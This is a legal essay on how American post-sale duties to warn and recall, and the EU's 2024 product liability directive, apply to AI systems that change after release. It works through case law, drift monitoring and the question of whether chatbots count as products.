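# Duties to warn and recall after sale, applied to AI systems that change in use

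## What the Restatement says about warnings and recalls after sale

Product liability is the branch of American law that governs when the maker or seller of a product must pay for an injury the product causes. Most of its rules concern the product's condition on the day of sale. A smaller group, the post-sale duties, concerns whether the seller warns people of a danger discovered later and whether it takes the product back or repairs it. Courts developed these duties in cases about car brakes, wheel rims and farm machines, which change mainly through wear after they leave the factory. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep changing in other ways, because their makers update them remotely, they adapt to their users, or they lose accuracy as conditions around them shift.

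Product liability is mostly state law. The usual reference point across the states is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. A Restatement summarises common law, the law judges make case by case. Each section has a short rule, followed by comments explaining it. It binds a court only once that court adopts it, and a court may adopt some parts and reject others. In *Delaney v Deere and Co* (2000), for example, the Kansas Supreme Court rejected a single comment.

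*A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) reproduces the final draft of section 2, which defines three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable for it no matter how careful its quality control was. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe. All three tests apply at the time of sale or distribution.

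Judging a product as of the date of sale leaves a gap. If a danger emerges later that nobody could have foreseen at that date, the design passes the test, and so do the warnings, because a seller cannot warn of what it has no means of knowing. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.* (1993), the Kansas Supreme Court added that, under strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), a product that was acceptable without a warning when it left the maker cannot become unreasonably dangerous later for lack of one. So a maker could learn that its machine kills people, tell nobody, and owe nothing under the point-of-sale rules. Yet the maker usually hears about accidents first, and Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) reports that defenders of a post-sale duty stress that the maker is also best placed to pass the news on.

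### Section 10: warnings

Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm to persons or property if it gave no warning after the sale and a reasonable person in its position would have given one. This is a negligence rule, meaning that liability depends on a failure to take reasonable care. A reasonable seller would warn when four conditions all hold. In the final text, which the Illinois Supreme Court printed in *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), they amount to this:

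1. The product could well injure people or damage property, the risk is a substantial one, and the seller knows of it or reasonably should know.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A seller can have a duty to warn even if the product was not defective by the standards at the time of sale. The Illinois justices emphasized this point, which comes from the first comment to the section and broadens the rule more than anything else in it.

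The conditions apply to each seller separately. A manufacturer that has collected accident reports may owe a warning while a retailer that has heard nothing owes none. If the retailer later learns of the danger, the same four conditions determine whether it must warn. According to the comments on the third condition that Steenson summarises, a seller with sales records can write to its buyers, but one without them may have to rely on the press and broadcasters, and the cost rises with the number of people to warn. The reporters (the professors who drafted the text) did not draw a sharp line between warning of a risk and telling owners about a safety improvement. They thought a seller may sometimes have to mention the fix if the new risk is serious and the fix is practical.

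Two cases from Minnesota, whose law Steenson finds close to section 10, illustrate how courts weigh these factors. In *Hodder v. Goodyear* (1988) the product was a multi-piece wheel rim that could explode during servicing. Mechanics had used hundreds of thousands of these rims in millions of tyre changes, and about 134 had exploded, many through misuse or bad servicing. Goodyear had stopped making the rims by 1969, but it still lost because the explosions usually killed or badly hurt someone, it had known since the late 1950s that the rims could be unpredictable, it had advertised them until 1977 and kept selling tyres for them, and it had already undertaken to warn. Five years later a federal court refused to extend the duty to the maker of a grain auger that had caught a farmer's foot. That injury was also grave, but the maker knew of only a handful of other accidents and users could see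 the danger.

In the comments, the drafters express concern about the burden of warning after sale. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, quotes them as saying that warning past buyers may be "difficult" and "daunting", that it is "invariably costly", and that a duty to do it for every risk could put "crushing burdens" on sellers. The drafters therefore require the judge, before a jury hears the claim, to check that there is proof on each of the four conditions and to consider carefully the reasons against a duty as well as those for it. The reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, expressed similar concerns. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, quotes them calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

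The Restatement's comments also limit how far sellers must go to look for risks. As Smith quotes them, "constantly monitoring product performance in the field is usually too burdensome" to require. The duty normally arises when news of a risk reaches the seller, such as reports of injuries. But it also covers risks the seller "reasonably should know" about, so a seller can't avoid it by ignoring signs of danger. The insurer Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* acknowledges that how much a maker must do to learn of risks remains unsettled. In a 1989 case about an intrauterine device, a federal court in Minnesota said that a maker with no sign of danger need not keep testing, but one that receives credible evidence of danger should test the product and then decide what to do.

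Prescription drugs are the main exception. In *Richter v. Limax International Inc*, the federal appeals court quoted a Kansas rule that treats a drug company as an expert in its field and holds it to what it should know from its own research, the cases reported to it and the scientific literature. The company must pass that knowledge to doctors for as long as it markets the drug. New Jersey's Supreme Court likewise held in *Feldman v Lederle* that drug makers must warn of dangers they could discover from reasonably obtainable knowledge. An Illinois appellate decision requires a drug maker to notify the medical profession of side effects that emerge in use, although Illinois is otherwise strict with plaintiffs on this subject. American courts have mostly declined to impose a duty to keep up with a product over its whole life outside medicine, and the Kansas justices in *Patton* expressly confined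 their own drug precedent to drugs.

### Section 11: recalls

A recall is a campaign to take back, repair or disable products that users already have. Section 11 is much narrower than section 10. The seller is liable for failing to recall only if a government directive, issued under a statute or regulation, specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has voluntarily undertaken one. In either case, the injured person must also show that the seller carried out the recall unreasonably.

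If a regulator could have ordered a recall but chose to wait, section 11 gives an injured owner no claim, however strong the evidence of danger was. The section also covers voluntary recalls, because many sellers start one when they can see an official order coming, and the drafters did not want a company to lower its obligations by acting before the order.

The comments defend this restraint on two grounds. The first is that manufacturers redesign many products from time to time to make them safer, and a duty to recall the older units after each improvement would impose what the drafters call "incalculable costs." The concern is as much about incentives as money, since such a duty might discourage firms from improving their products. The second is that an agency can gather data on all the units in use and on how a recall would affect prices and people who depend on the product, whereas a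 jury sees one injured person and one machine.

The strength of both arguments varies by product. The cost argument depends on a recall requiring someone to find the product and physically work on it, and the agency argument depends on an agency having the power to recall that product. The *Patton* opinion lists federal recall statutes for cars, consumer products, boats and medical devices. These statutes cover an AI system only when it is part of one of those products.

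### How the states received the rules

Courts have been fairly receptive to a post-sale duty to warn. Some of this law is older than the Restatement. *Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Ross, 2019) traces the duty to 1959, when Michigan's Supreme Court held that General Motors should have told owners about a brake defect it discovered soon after the cars went on sale. Smith cites a 2009 survey by Ross and a co-author that called the reception of section 10 "mixed but generally favorable", and an earlier count of more than thirty states with some version of a post-sale duty. Those figures are now old, and the duty varies considerably among the states counted. New Jersey deals with later-discovered dangers by statute. According to Porter Wright's *Ohio Supreme Court considers manufacturers' postmarket duty to warn consumers*, Ohio's Supreme Court drew on decisions from other states, one of which relied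 on this Restatement, although Ohio has never adopted it. In 2012, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reasoned that a lack of state precedent did not rule the theory out.

Smith notes that the claim may let plaintiffs overcome a statute of repose, which bars suits a fixed number of years after sale, or the defence that a user had substantially modified the product.

*Patton* shows a court accepting warnings and refusing recalls in the same opinion. In 1977 Ryan Patton's father bought a field cultivator, a machine 28 feet wide with two wings that fold upright on hydraulic cylinders. In 1990 Patton changed a cylinder, stood under the raised wing and pulled out the pin that locked it. The wing fell on him. The manufacturer had known of no such accident in 1977, but others had occurred from about 1983, and in that year a competitor, Deere & Company, began a mandatory programme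 to fit safety devices to its own folding cultivators. An executive at the defendant company learned of Deere's programme some years later and considered it an acceptable risk not to follow suit. (The court took the plaintiff's facts as true for the purpose of its ruling.)

A federal judge had asked the Kansas justices four questions. They gave a "qualified yes" to a duty to warn, whether through dealers or directly, and said no to any duty to recall or to retrofit, which means adding a later safety improvement to a product already sold. The duty to warn applies only if the defect existed at manufacture, was unforeseeable at the point of sale and turns out to threaten life, and if the maker can readily identify or trace the buyers. The maker gets a reasonable time to act. The justices listed eight factors for judging what the maker did, including the likelihood of harm, the number of units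 sold, the cost of finding current users and whether the maker still had a relationship with them. In this case, the dealer had kept a list of its customers' equipment and had repaired the cultivator at issue in 1987.

The manufacturer argued that good farm machinery lasts for decades, so a continuing obligation for every old machine would lead a prudent company to build machines that wore out in a few years. The justices' flexible standard partly addresses this concern, since they refused to require manufacturers to tell past customers about each advance in the state of the art. On recalls, they gave much the same reasons that the Restatement's drafters published five years later.

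*Jablonski* limits the duty to warn after sale. An object in the trunk of a 1993 Lincoln Town Car punctured the fuel tank in a crash. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Ford should have told owners about a protective trunk pack it had developed for police cars about a decade after the sale. The trial judge gave the jury an instruction that copied section 10 almost word for word, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that this was an error. Illinois recognises a continuing duty to warn if the maker knew or should have known of the hazard when it made the product, but not if the maker first discovers the hazard later.

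The justices declined to adopt section 10 on these facts but did not rule out doing so in future. They added that the plaintiffs would have failed under section 10 anyway. Ford might well have been able to find owners through vehicle identification numbers, but the jury heard no evidence of that, and the trunk pack did not suit the Town Car. *Jablonski* is therefore weaker authority against section 10 than its result suggests.

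The three positions differ on a machine sold with a flaw that no one could have found at the time. Section 10 can require a warning, and so can Kansas if the flaw threatens life and the buyers are traceable. Illinois requires none. If the machine had no flaw when sold and became dangerous because of something that happened later, only section 10 applies, since the duty in *Patton* depends on a defect that was there from the start.

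There is far less disagreement about recalls. The fullest recent survey is a post by a lawyer writing as Bexis on the Drug and Device Law blog, which is openly written by defence lawyers. The post cites decisions up to December 2025, including rulings from the highest courts of New York, Michigan, Kentucky, Hawaii, Iowa and Wyoming, and dozens of federal opinions predicting what other states would do. Bexis overstates the case in places. He writes that Illinois "rejects" post-sale warning duties, for example, which omits both the continuing duty and the possibility that the *Jablonski* court left open. His list of recall cases is harder to dispute, although a few aviation decisions have gone the other way and the Michigan court allowed for exceptions in *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995).

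### Four ways an AI system changes after release

All these cases concern a physical object that the maker no longer controlled. Whether software counts as a product is a separate dispute. Assuming it does, an AI system can change after release in at least four ways.

- The maker can send an update through a network, often called an over-the-air update. A carmaker installs new driving software overnight, and in the morning its cars brake later for cyclists than they did the day before.
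- The surroundings can change while the model stays the same. A locked model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, do not change with use, but its accuracy can still fall as the data it meets comes to differ from the data it learned from, which is one form of drift. A hospital replaces its X-ray machines, and a model that used to catch pneumonia on the old images starts to miss it.
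- The system can go on learning on the user's own device, a process known as continual learning. An insulin pump adapts its dosing to one patient's readings during a week of illness, then gives too much when the patient recovers.
- The developer can alter a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and which customers reach through a network. A pharmacy's chatbot gives different advice about doses on Tuesday than it gave on Monday, because the company that supplies the underlying model has replaced it and the pharmacy has installed nothing.

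## When an AI system counts as sold

Sections 10 and 11 apply only to a business that sells or otherwise distributes products. A court therefore has to decide whether an AI system is a product, and whether its developer distributed it, before asking whether the developer should have warned users or recalled the system. If the system has changed since release, the court also has to choose the date as of which it judges the system.

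### Is it a product?

Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, qualify when people distribute and use them in much the same way as goods, but services do not. A robot lawn mower clearly fits the definition. A hosted chatbot is harder to classify, because the customer receives no copy of the software and could equally be buying a service.

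The first major case about such a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, began after a 14-year-old boy who had allegedly fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the product claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her holding that the app counts as a product when a claim concerns flaws in the app itself, but not when it concerns the ideas or expression the app contains. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools.

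That distinction is hard to apply to a system that answers questions. A missing age check is a feature of the app, but a wrong dose from a pharmacy's chatbot consists of words, which the pharmacy could argue are expression. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is strong for chatbots, which do little except produce words. Goldman also argues that intangible things should never be products. Taken literally, this would leave an overnight update to a car's braking software outside product law unless a court treated the update as part of the car.

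Conway also let the boy's mother pursue Google as the maker of a component, on allegations that Google had built the underlying model and helped fit it into the app. If other courts accept that theory, a company that replaces the model a pharmacy's chatbot runs on could owe duties to people who have never heard of the company. But *Garcia* is only a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and other courts are free to disagree. The court refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review.

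Other courts have split over whether similar software is a product. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the question unsettled and lists rulings on both sides. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and a federal judge in California held in 2023 that certain design features of social media platforms are products or parts of products. A California state court decided the same year that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims go ahead.

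A negligence claim can survive a ruling that the defendant's system is not a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the product claims did not reach the jury because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products.

Chatbot makers are now making the same argument. OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argued in a May 2026 motion that chatbots' dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In February 2026, a California judge grouped at least nine suits against OpenAI as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability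 Cases* (2026), but that order concerned coordination, and its title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. If courts agree with Google, the post-sale rules will not apply to the systems that change most after release.

Legislatures could settle this by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI developers, including liability for design defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and that states could still adopt stronger protections. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) presents a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It would declare the most advanced models products and their developers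 manufacturers. But calling a model a product does not determine whether or when its developer distributed it.

### Did anyone distribute it?

A business can distribute a product without selling it. In 1970, California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to businesses that lease goods, and section 20 of the Restatement covers businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. A company whose free chatbot attracts paying subscribers would probably be covered.

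Ramakrishnan points out that this still leaves out many cases. A developer might store a dangerous model so carelessly that an employee steals it, lend a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there, or use a model only inside the company. In one of his examples, a developer deploys an unreleased model on message boards to sell subscriptions to its other chatbots. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Because the developer has not sold or distributed that model, the brother has no product liability claim, though he may have a negligence claim.

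Open-weight models are a borderline case. Releasing the weights to increase demand for something else the company sells is arguably commercial distribution, in Ramakrishnan's view, while releasing them with no commercial motive almost certainly isn't. This produces an odd result under section 10. Suppose two developers each learn that a model they released a year ago gives lethal medical advice. The one that hoped to profit from the release may have to warn people and the other would not, although anyone who downloaded either model faces the same danger.

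Courts could interpret "distribution" broadly enough to cover both developers. But product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so Ramakrishnan warns that this interpretation would also cover a hobbyist who builds a free app on the model. Courts would then need an exception for hobbyists, and each such exception would make the law less predictable.

### Which date counts?

For a system that its developer did distribute, the traditional date is the day of the original sale. This assumes that the seller gives up control of the product then. Smith argued that this was becoming less true. In 2009, for example, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindles. Robert Peck, in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* (2022), adds that in 2019 Tesla temporarily lifted a software limit on the range of some of its cars so that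 owners could drive farther from Hurricane Dorian.

Smith instead proposes treating each update as a new sale. Any fault the update introduces or leaves in place would then be an ordinary design defect, and an injured person could sue over it without relying on a post-sale duty.

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, uses a rule based on control. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. To decide whether a product was defective, a court considers the moment the maker put it on the market or, if the maker kept control afterwards, the moment that control ended. A maker has control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else. The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning.

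A maker can normally defend itself under the directive by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

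### One accident under the three rules

A company sells a robot lawn mower in March 2024. The mower uses a model to recognise people and animals in camera images. In June 2026 the company sends an update meant to stop the mower from halting at every garden ornament. In May 2027 the mower fails to recognise a toddler lying in the grass and cuts her foot.

This could have happened in two ways. The update may have made the model worse at recognising small children. Or the model may always have had this weakness, which nobody could have discovered in 2024, which published tests revealed early in 2026, and which the update did not fix.

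If the original sale fixes the date, the family has no design claim in either case, because the mower was acceptable by the standards of March 2024. The family must show either that section 10 required the company to warn them or, in an ordinary negligence claim, that the company prepared the update carelessly.

If the update counts as a new sale, the sale date moves to June 2026, which helps the family. If the update caused the problem, the previous version of the software is good evidence that a safer design was possible. That matters because, as Peck complains, proving a reasonable alternative design for software can mean paying experts to examine the code and fix it. If the weakness was there from the start, the company is judged in light of the tests that researchers had published by June 2026.

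Suppose these events happened a few years later, when the European directive was in force. The company could still send updates to the mower on the day of the accident, so its control had not ended. It could escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the weakness with the scientific knowledge available during the period of control. That period includes the eleven months between the update and the accident, so a test published a month before the accident could defeat the defence. Under the new-sale rule, the same test would come too late to count.

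The mower falls under the older European directive of 1985 because the company marketed it in 2024. A large update sent after 9 December 2026 might change that. Under the new directive, a substantially modified product gets a new market date for some purposes, and according to the recitals, a software update or continual learning can count as a substantial modification.

The choice of date also affects when a statute of repose bars a suit, which can be before the injury happens. The repose period varies by state, so the table assumes ten years, which is also the general limit in the European directive.

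| Rule | Knowledge expected of the maker | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Original sale | What it could have known in March 2024 | March 2034 |
| New sale with each update | What it could have known in June 2026 | June 2036, for faults the update introduced or left |
| Control (European directive) | What anyone could have discovered up to the accident in May 2027 | March 2034, unless the update substantially modified the mower |

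Under all three rules, the family could sue over an accident in 2027 if they also met the shorter deadline that runs from the injury. If the accident happened in 2035, they could clearly sue only under the new-sale rule. The European rule moves the date for judging safety but usually doesn't change the longer deadline.

A new sale need not extend the deadline for the whole machine. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which bars most suits over small aircraft 18 years after delivery but starts a new 18-year period for each replacement part. A court that followed this pattern would allow more time to sue over the mower's updated vision model, but the deadline for suing over its original blade guard would still be 2034.

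More seriously, the new-sale rule rewards neglect. A company that improves its mower every month keeps renewing its liability, while one that abandons its mower in 2025 keeps the 2024 sale date. The rule also doesn't cover drift. If a hospital changes its X-ray machines and a locked model starts to miss pneumonia, the maker has sent no update, so there is no new sale. The same is true of an insulin pump that learns a bad dosing pattern by itself. A rule based on control can cover both cases if the maker was able to send a correction.

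It is harder to tell when control ends than when a sale took place, though. An owner may disconnect a mower from the network or refuse to install updates, and the developer of an open-weight model loses control of each copy when someone downloads it. For downloaded copies, the European rule gives much the same date as the traditional one.

Peck would move American law in the European direction. He argues that a connected product "never really leaves the hands of the manufacturer", because it keeps sending data back and receiving updates. He compares the maker and the buyer to co-owners and would place liability on the one in control. When a car is driving itself, that is the manufacturer, because the person inside is more like a passenger. Peck favours strict liability for the manufacturer in that case. The comparison fits cars better than it fits products whose owners decide which updates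 to install. Peck himself cites RAND researchers who suggest that a car owner who rejects a security update could be liable for the damage that follows.

### The case for ordinary negligence

A plaintiff who sues for ordinary negligence does not need a sale date. The duty to take reasonable care generally applies whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A jury could therefore consider what the mower company did in 2024, including how it tested the update and handled any complaints that followed. A statute of repose may still bar the suit if it covers every claim about a product.

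Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots and AI agents. Negligence applies to stolen models, in-house AI sales agents and non-commercial releases, which product liability does not cover. He also thinks product liability draws jurors' attention to the finished product and away from the developer's procedures.

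A standard California jury instruction on design defects tells jurors to weigh a design's benefits against its risks, and to consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. But a developer finds a model's weights through an automated process of trial and error, rather than designing them the way an engineer designs a blade guard. If the complaint is that the developer tested the model too little before release, asking jurors about alternative designs is confusing or, at best, an indirect way of asking about testing.

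Some failures involve no design flaw. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, software flags suspicious uses of a model and employees review the flags. How much human review is reasonable depends on how good the software is. A jury can consider the software and the review together in a negligence claim, but only the software in a design claim.

Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability developed to protect consumers, and that some of its tests still depend on what a consumer expects. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker after a third party turned its product into a weapon. The plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, even though the victims were not farmers using fertiliser. An AI model that helps one person harm another raises the same difficulty.

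Catherine Sharkey, perhaps the leading defender of product liability for AI, answers the point about procedures. According to Ramakrishnan, she argues that a plaintiff can use a developer's choices, such as how it prepared its data and tested its model, as evidence in a product claim. He agrees that the evidence is admissible but expects the design question to distort the weight jurors give it. Plaintiffs can often bring negligence and product claims together, but he doubts this solves the problem, because the same jury hears both and courts may reject verdicts that treat them differently. In a 1998 case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court reasoned that General Motors could not have designed the car negligently if its design was not defective.

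I expect Sharkey's answer to be enough in many cases where the developer's testing left a visible fault in the model. It does not help with the mistakes of a careless human reviewer, because those mistakes are not part of a product.

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, raises a different objection to negligence. A plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. A plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model produced its output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a class of reasonable claims. In warning cases, for example, some courts presume that the user would have heeded an adequate warning.

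The argument about procedures matters less for section 10 than for design defects, because section 10 is already a negligence rule concerned with the seller's conduct. The gaps in scope matter as much for section 10 as for design defects. If nobody has distributed a product, there is no seller to whom section 10 applies, and any duty to warn has to come from the general law of negligence.

### The American Law Institute's project

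The American Law Institute, which wrote the Restatement, is now preparing guidance on AI, titled *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Its council approved the project in October 2024. The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Mark Geistfeld of New York University said when the project began that the Institute chose to write principles because there was not yet enough case law to restate.

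The project's reporters, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, are drafting the text, and one of them has already argued in print that negligence should come first. Sharkey, Smith and Peck are also taking part, along with lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The finished principles will not bind courts.

The project was still under way in summer 2026. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) records no vote on it at the May annual meeting. The Institute scheduled a meeting for 30 October 2026 to discuss a preliminary draft.

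## The duty to warn when the maker can watch the system in use

When the drafters wrote section 10, a manufacturer usually learned that a product was dangerous from injury reports, and often had no list of the product's users. Smith argues that connected products are changing this, because their sellers can increasingly see how people use them, reach those people and control the product itself. He thinks this weakens every reason the section gives for limiting the duty to warn.

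Smith considers each condition for a duty to warn in turn. A carmaker whose cars report system errors and unusual braking can find a hidden fault before it hurts anyone. Service contracts, loyalty programmes and software licences help the carmaker identify users, including some who were not the original buyers. The carmaker can contact them directly, and some products can display the warning themselves. Since this costs little, a smaller risk is enough to justify a warning. Smith cautions that reaching the last few users may still be expensive, and that courts may count the loss of privacy as part of the burden.

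Smith was writing in 2013, mainly about cars. For AI systems, knowledge is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because a company can collect a great deal of data about its system without finding out that it has got worse.

### Do logs amount to knowledge?

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that screens X-rays for a disease and sends the company telemetry (automatic reports on its own operation). Several hospitals replace their X-ray machines, and the tool starts to flag fewer of their scans.

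*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks explicitly recorded in its system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when it was predictable from the company's own clinical data. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge, which means the law treats people as knowing what they should have known. Older cases give the argument some support, since courts have let plaintiffs use a manufacturer's internal studies to show that it had notice of a hazard, but people at the company had written those studies. The X-ray telemetry contains no explicit record of a risk, and what it shows may have a harmless explanation, such as fewer ill patients or new machines that cause fewer false alarms.

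To find out, the company needs the hospitals' records of which patients turned out to have the disease. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes monitoring as a shared job, in which developers track drift and hospitals check that a tool is safe in their clinical routines. It warns that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations.

Automatic alarms don't solve this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), citing work by Leest and colleagues, reports that poorly calibrated monitoring can produce large numbers of drift alarms with little guidance on what they mean. An alarm alone therefore doesn't give the company knowledge of a danger. The rule from the Minnesota intrauterine device case, that credible evidence of danger obliges the maker to test, is workable here. A single unexplained alarm probably isn't enough to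 trigger that duty, but a drop in flagged scans at every hospital that bought the same new machine should be enough to require a check against patient records.

A maker can also learn of a risk from outside sources. *AI Enters the Exam Room* (Lanphear, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested an AI health tool on simulated emergencies. The tool sometimes recommended routine care for conditions that the researchers classed as emergencies. After the study was published, the company behind the tool could hardly claim that it had no sign of the problem.

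### Must the maker look for drift?

The Restatement's comments say that constant monitoring is usually too burdensome to require. Smith answers that many sellers already do it. This is a good answer for a company whose tool already reports back, because adding a check for drift costs relatively little, but a weaker one for a company that would have to build the reporting system first.

In a 2026 interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, Geistfeld, one of the American Law Institute's reporters, said that anyone in a position to notice and control risky behaviour must take reasonable care to monitor it. If a developer only builds a model and other companies put it into use, those companies are the ones able to monitor it. For example, a pharmacy chatbot's operator may see every conversation while the developer of the underlying model sees none.

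The case for requiring a maker to look for drift is strongest when users can't see it themselves. Say the X-ray tool serves 200 hospitals, each with 1,000 patients a year who have the disease, and its miss rate rises from 5% to 8%. At one hospital, misses go from about four a month to about seven, which could be chance. Across all 200, they go from about 830 a month to about 1,330, an increase too large to be chance. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot user reading one exchange at a time can hardly notice a change over months that is obvious in the developer's combined data.

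That article concludes that developers have a duty to know, limited by what is reasonable. But it relies on the law of fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in someone else's interest, and section 10 requires less of an ordinary seller. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies, argues that consistent monitoring is cheaper and less harmful than waiting for an injured person to sue. It gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may misjudge claims involving long COVID.

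The maker of an insulin pump that learns from one patient can't predict exactly what dosing pattern the pump will pick up. Geistfeld thinks a developer only has to foresee the general kinds of failure, and that its safety obligations follow from those. The pump's maker should foresee that a pump that adapts during an illness may give too much insulin after the patient recovers. If it could have foreseen this on the day of sale, it owed the warning then, and the patient has an ordinary warning claim. Section 10 matters more if the pump sends its dosing records to the maker, because the maker might then owe that patient a warning about that particular pump.

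### The comparison with drugs

Courts already expect drug makers to keep up with research and reported side effects for as long as they market a drug. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses drugs as a model for AI that learns. Even after three phases of clinical trials, much about a drug remains unknown, because it will be taken by a larger and more varied group of people than those in the trials. When new evidence of risk appears, the manufacturer can take it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, and let the agency decide whether to add a warning. If the manufacturer keeps quiet, patients should be able to sue, and their suits bring the evidence into the open. Sharkey concludes that product liability should not be abandoned just because an AI system learns after release.

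Geistfeld also compares AI with drugs, but he focuses on probability. A drug maker may know that 3% of patients will suffer a side effect without knowing which 3%, and Geistfeld expects AI to make causation hard to prove in the same way.

Sharkey's comparison with drugs is limited because a drug's composition stays fixed, so evidence about it accumulates from one patient to the next. If a developer has replaced its model, injury reports about earlier versions may be a poor guide to the current one. Two insulin pumps that have learned from different patients are also effectively different products.

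Locked models fit the comparison better. An antibiotic can stop working as bacteria become resistant to it, even though its formula never changes. The X-ray tool similarly loses accuracy when hospitals buy new machines. For devices that do change, Sharkey describes a partial remedy that the FDA outlined in 2023. A maker may specify in advance which modifications it intends to make and how, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device. Versions that stay within such a plan should differ in known ways, which makes older reports easier to use.

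Two legal obstacles remain. Courts have mostly limited the stricter drug rule to medicine, and federal law can displace state claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most product liability claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's most rigorous review. The bar does not extend to devices that the agency cleared as similar to existing ones. Sharkey would let a claim proceed if it rests on evidence of risk that the FDA has not yet considered. Evidence of drift would normally qualify, because it did not exist when the agency reviewed the device.

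### Does liability discourage makers from looking?

Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information about risk, but Ramakrishnan worries that they will discourage developers from gathering it. A company that investigates its own product can cite the investigation as proof of care, but it also creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Such knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Regulators push drug and car makers to test and disclose anyway, but Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable regime.

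The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers for a cyberattack, the logs may provide evidence of it, but if the criminal downloaded an open-weight model, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. The need to prove causation can therefore give developers a reason to release open weights, the riskier option. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence a jury may also find that choice unreasonable, which gives developers a reason to avoid it.

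Section 10 covers what a seller "reasonably should know", which answers part of the objection. If the X-ray company has the telemetry and nobody reads it, a jury can still find that the company should have known about the drift. But a plaintiff must show what a reasonable check would have found, and that is difficult if the company kept no data. A company that found the drift and delayed its warning also risks punitive damages, which are harder to win against a company that failed to look.

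A company could go further and design its product to send no data back. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* distinguishes a design chosen to protect privacy, which legitimately limits the duty to know, from one chosen to keep the developer ignorant. The distinction is sensible, but the two designs may be technically identical, and a court would need evidence of the company's motive, such as internal emails, to tell them apart. The "should know" standard therefore works best against a maker that ignores data it already has.

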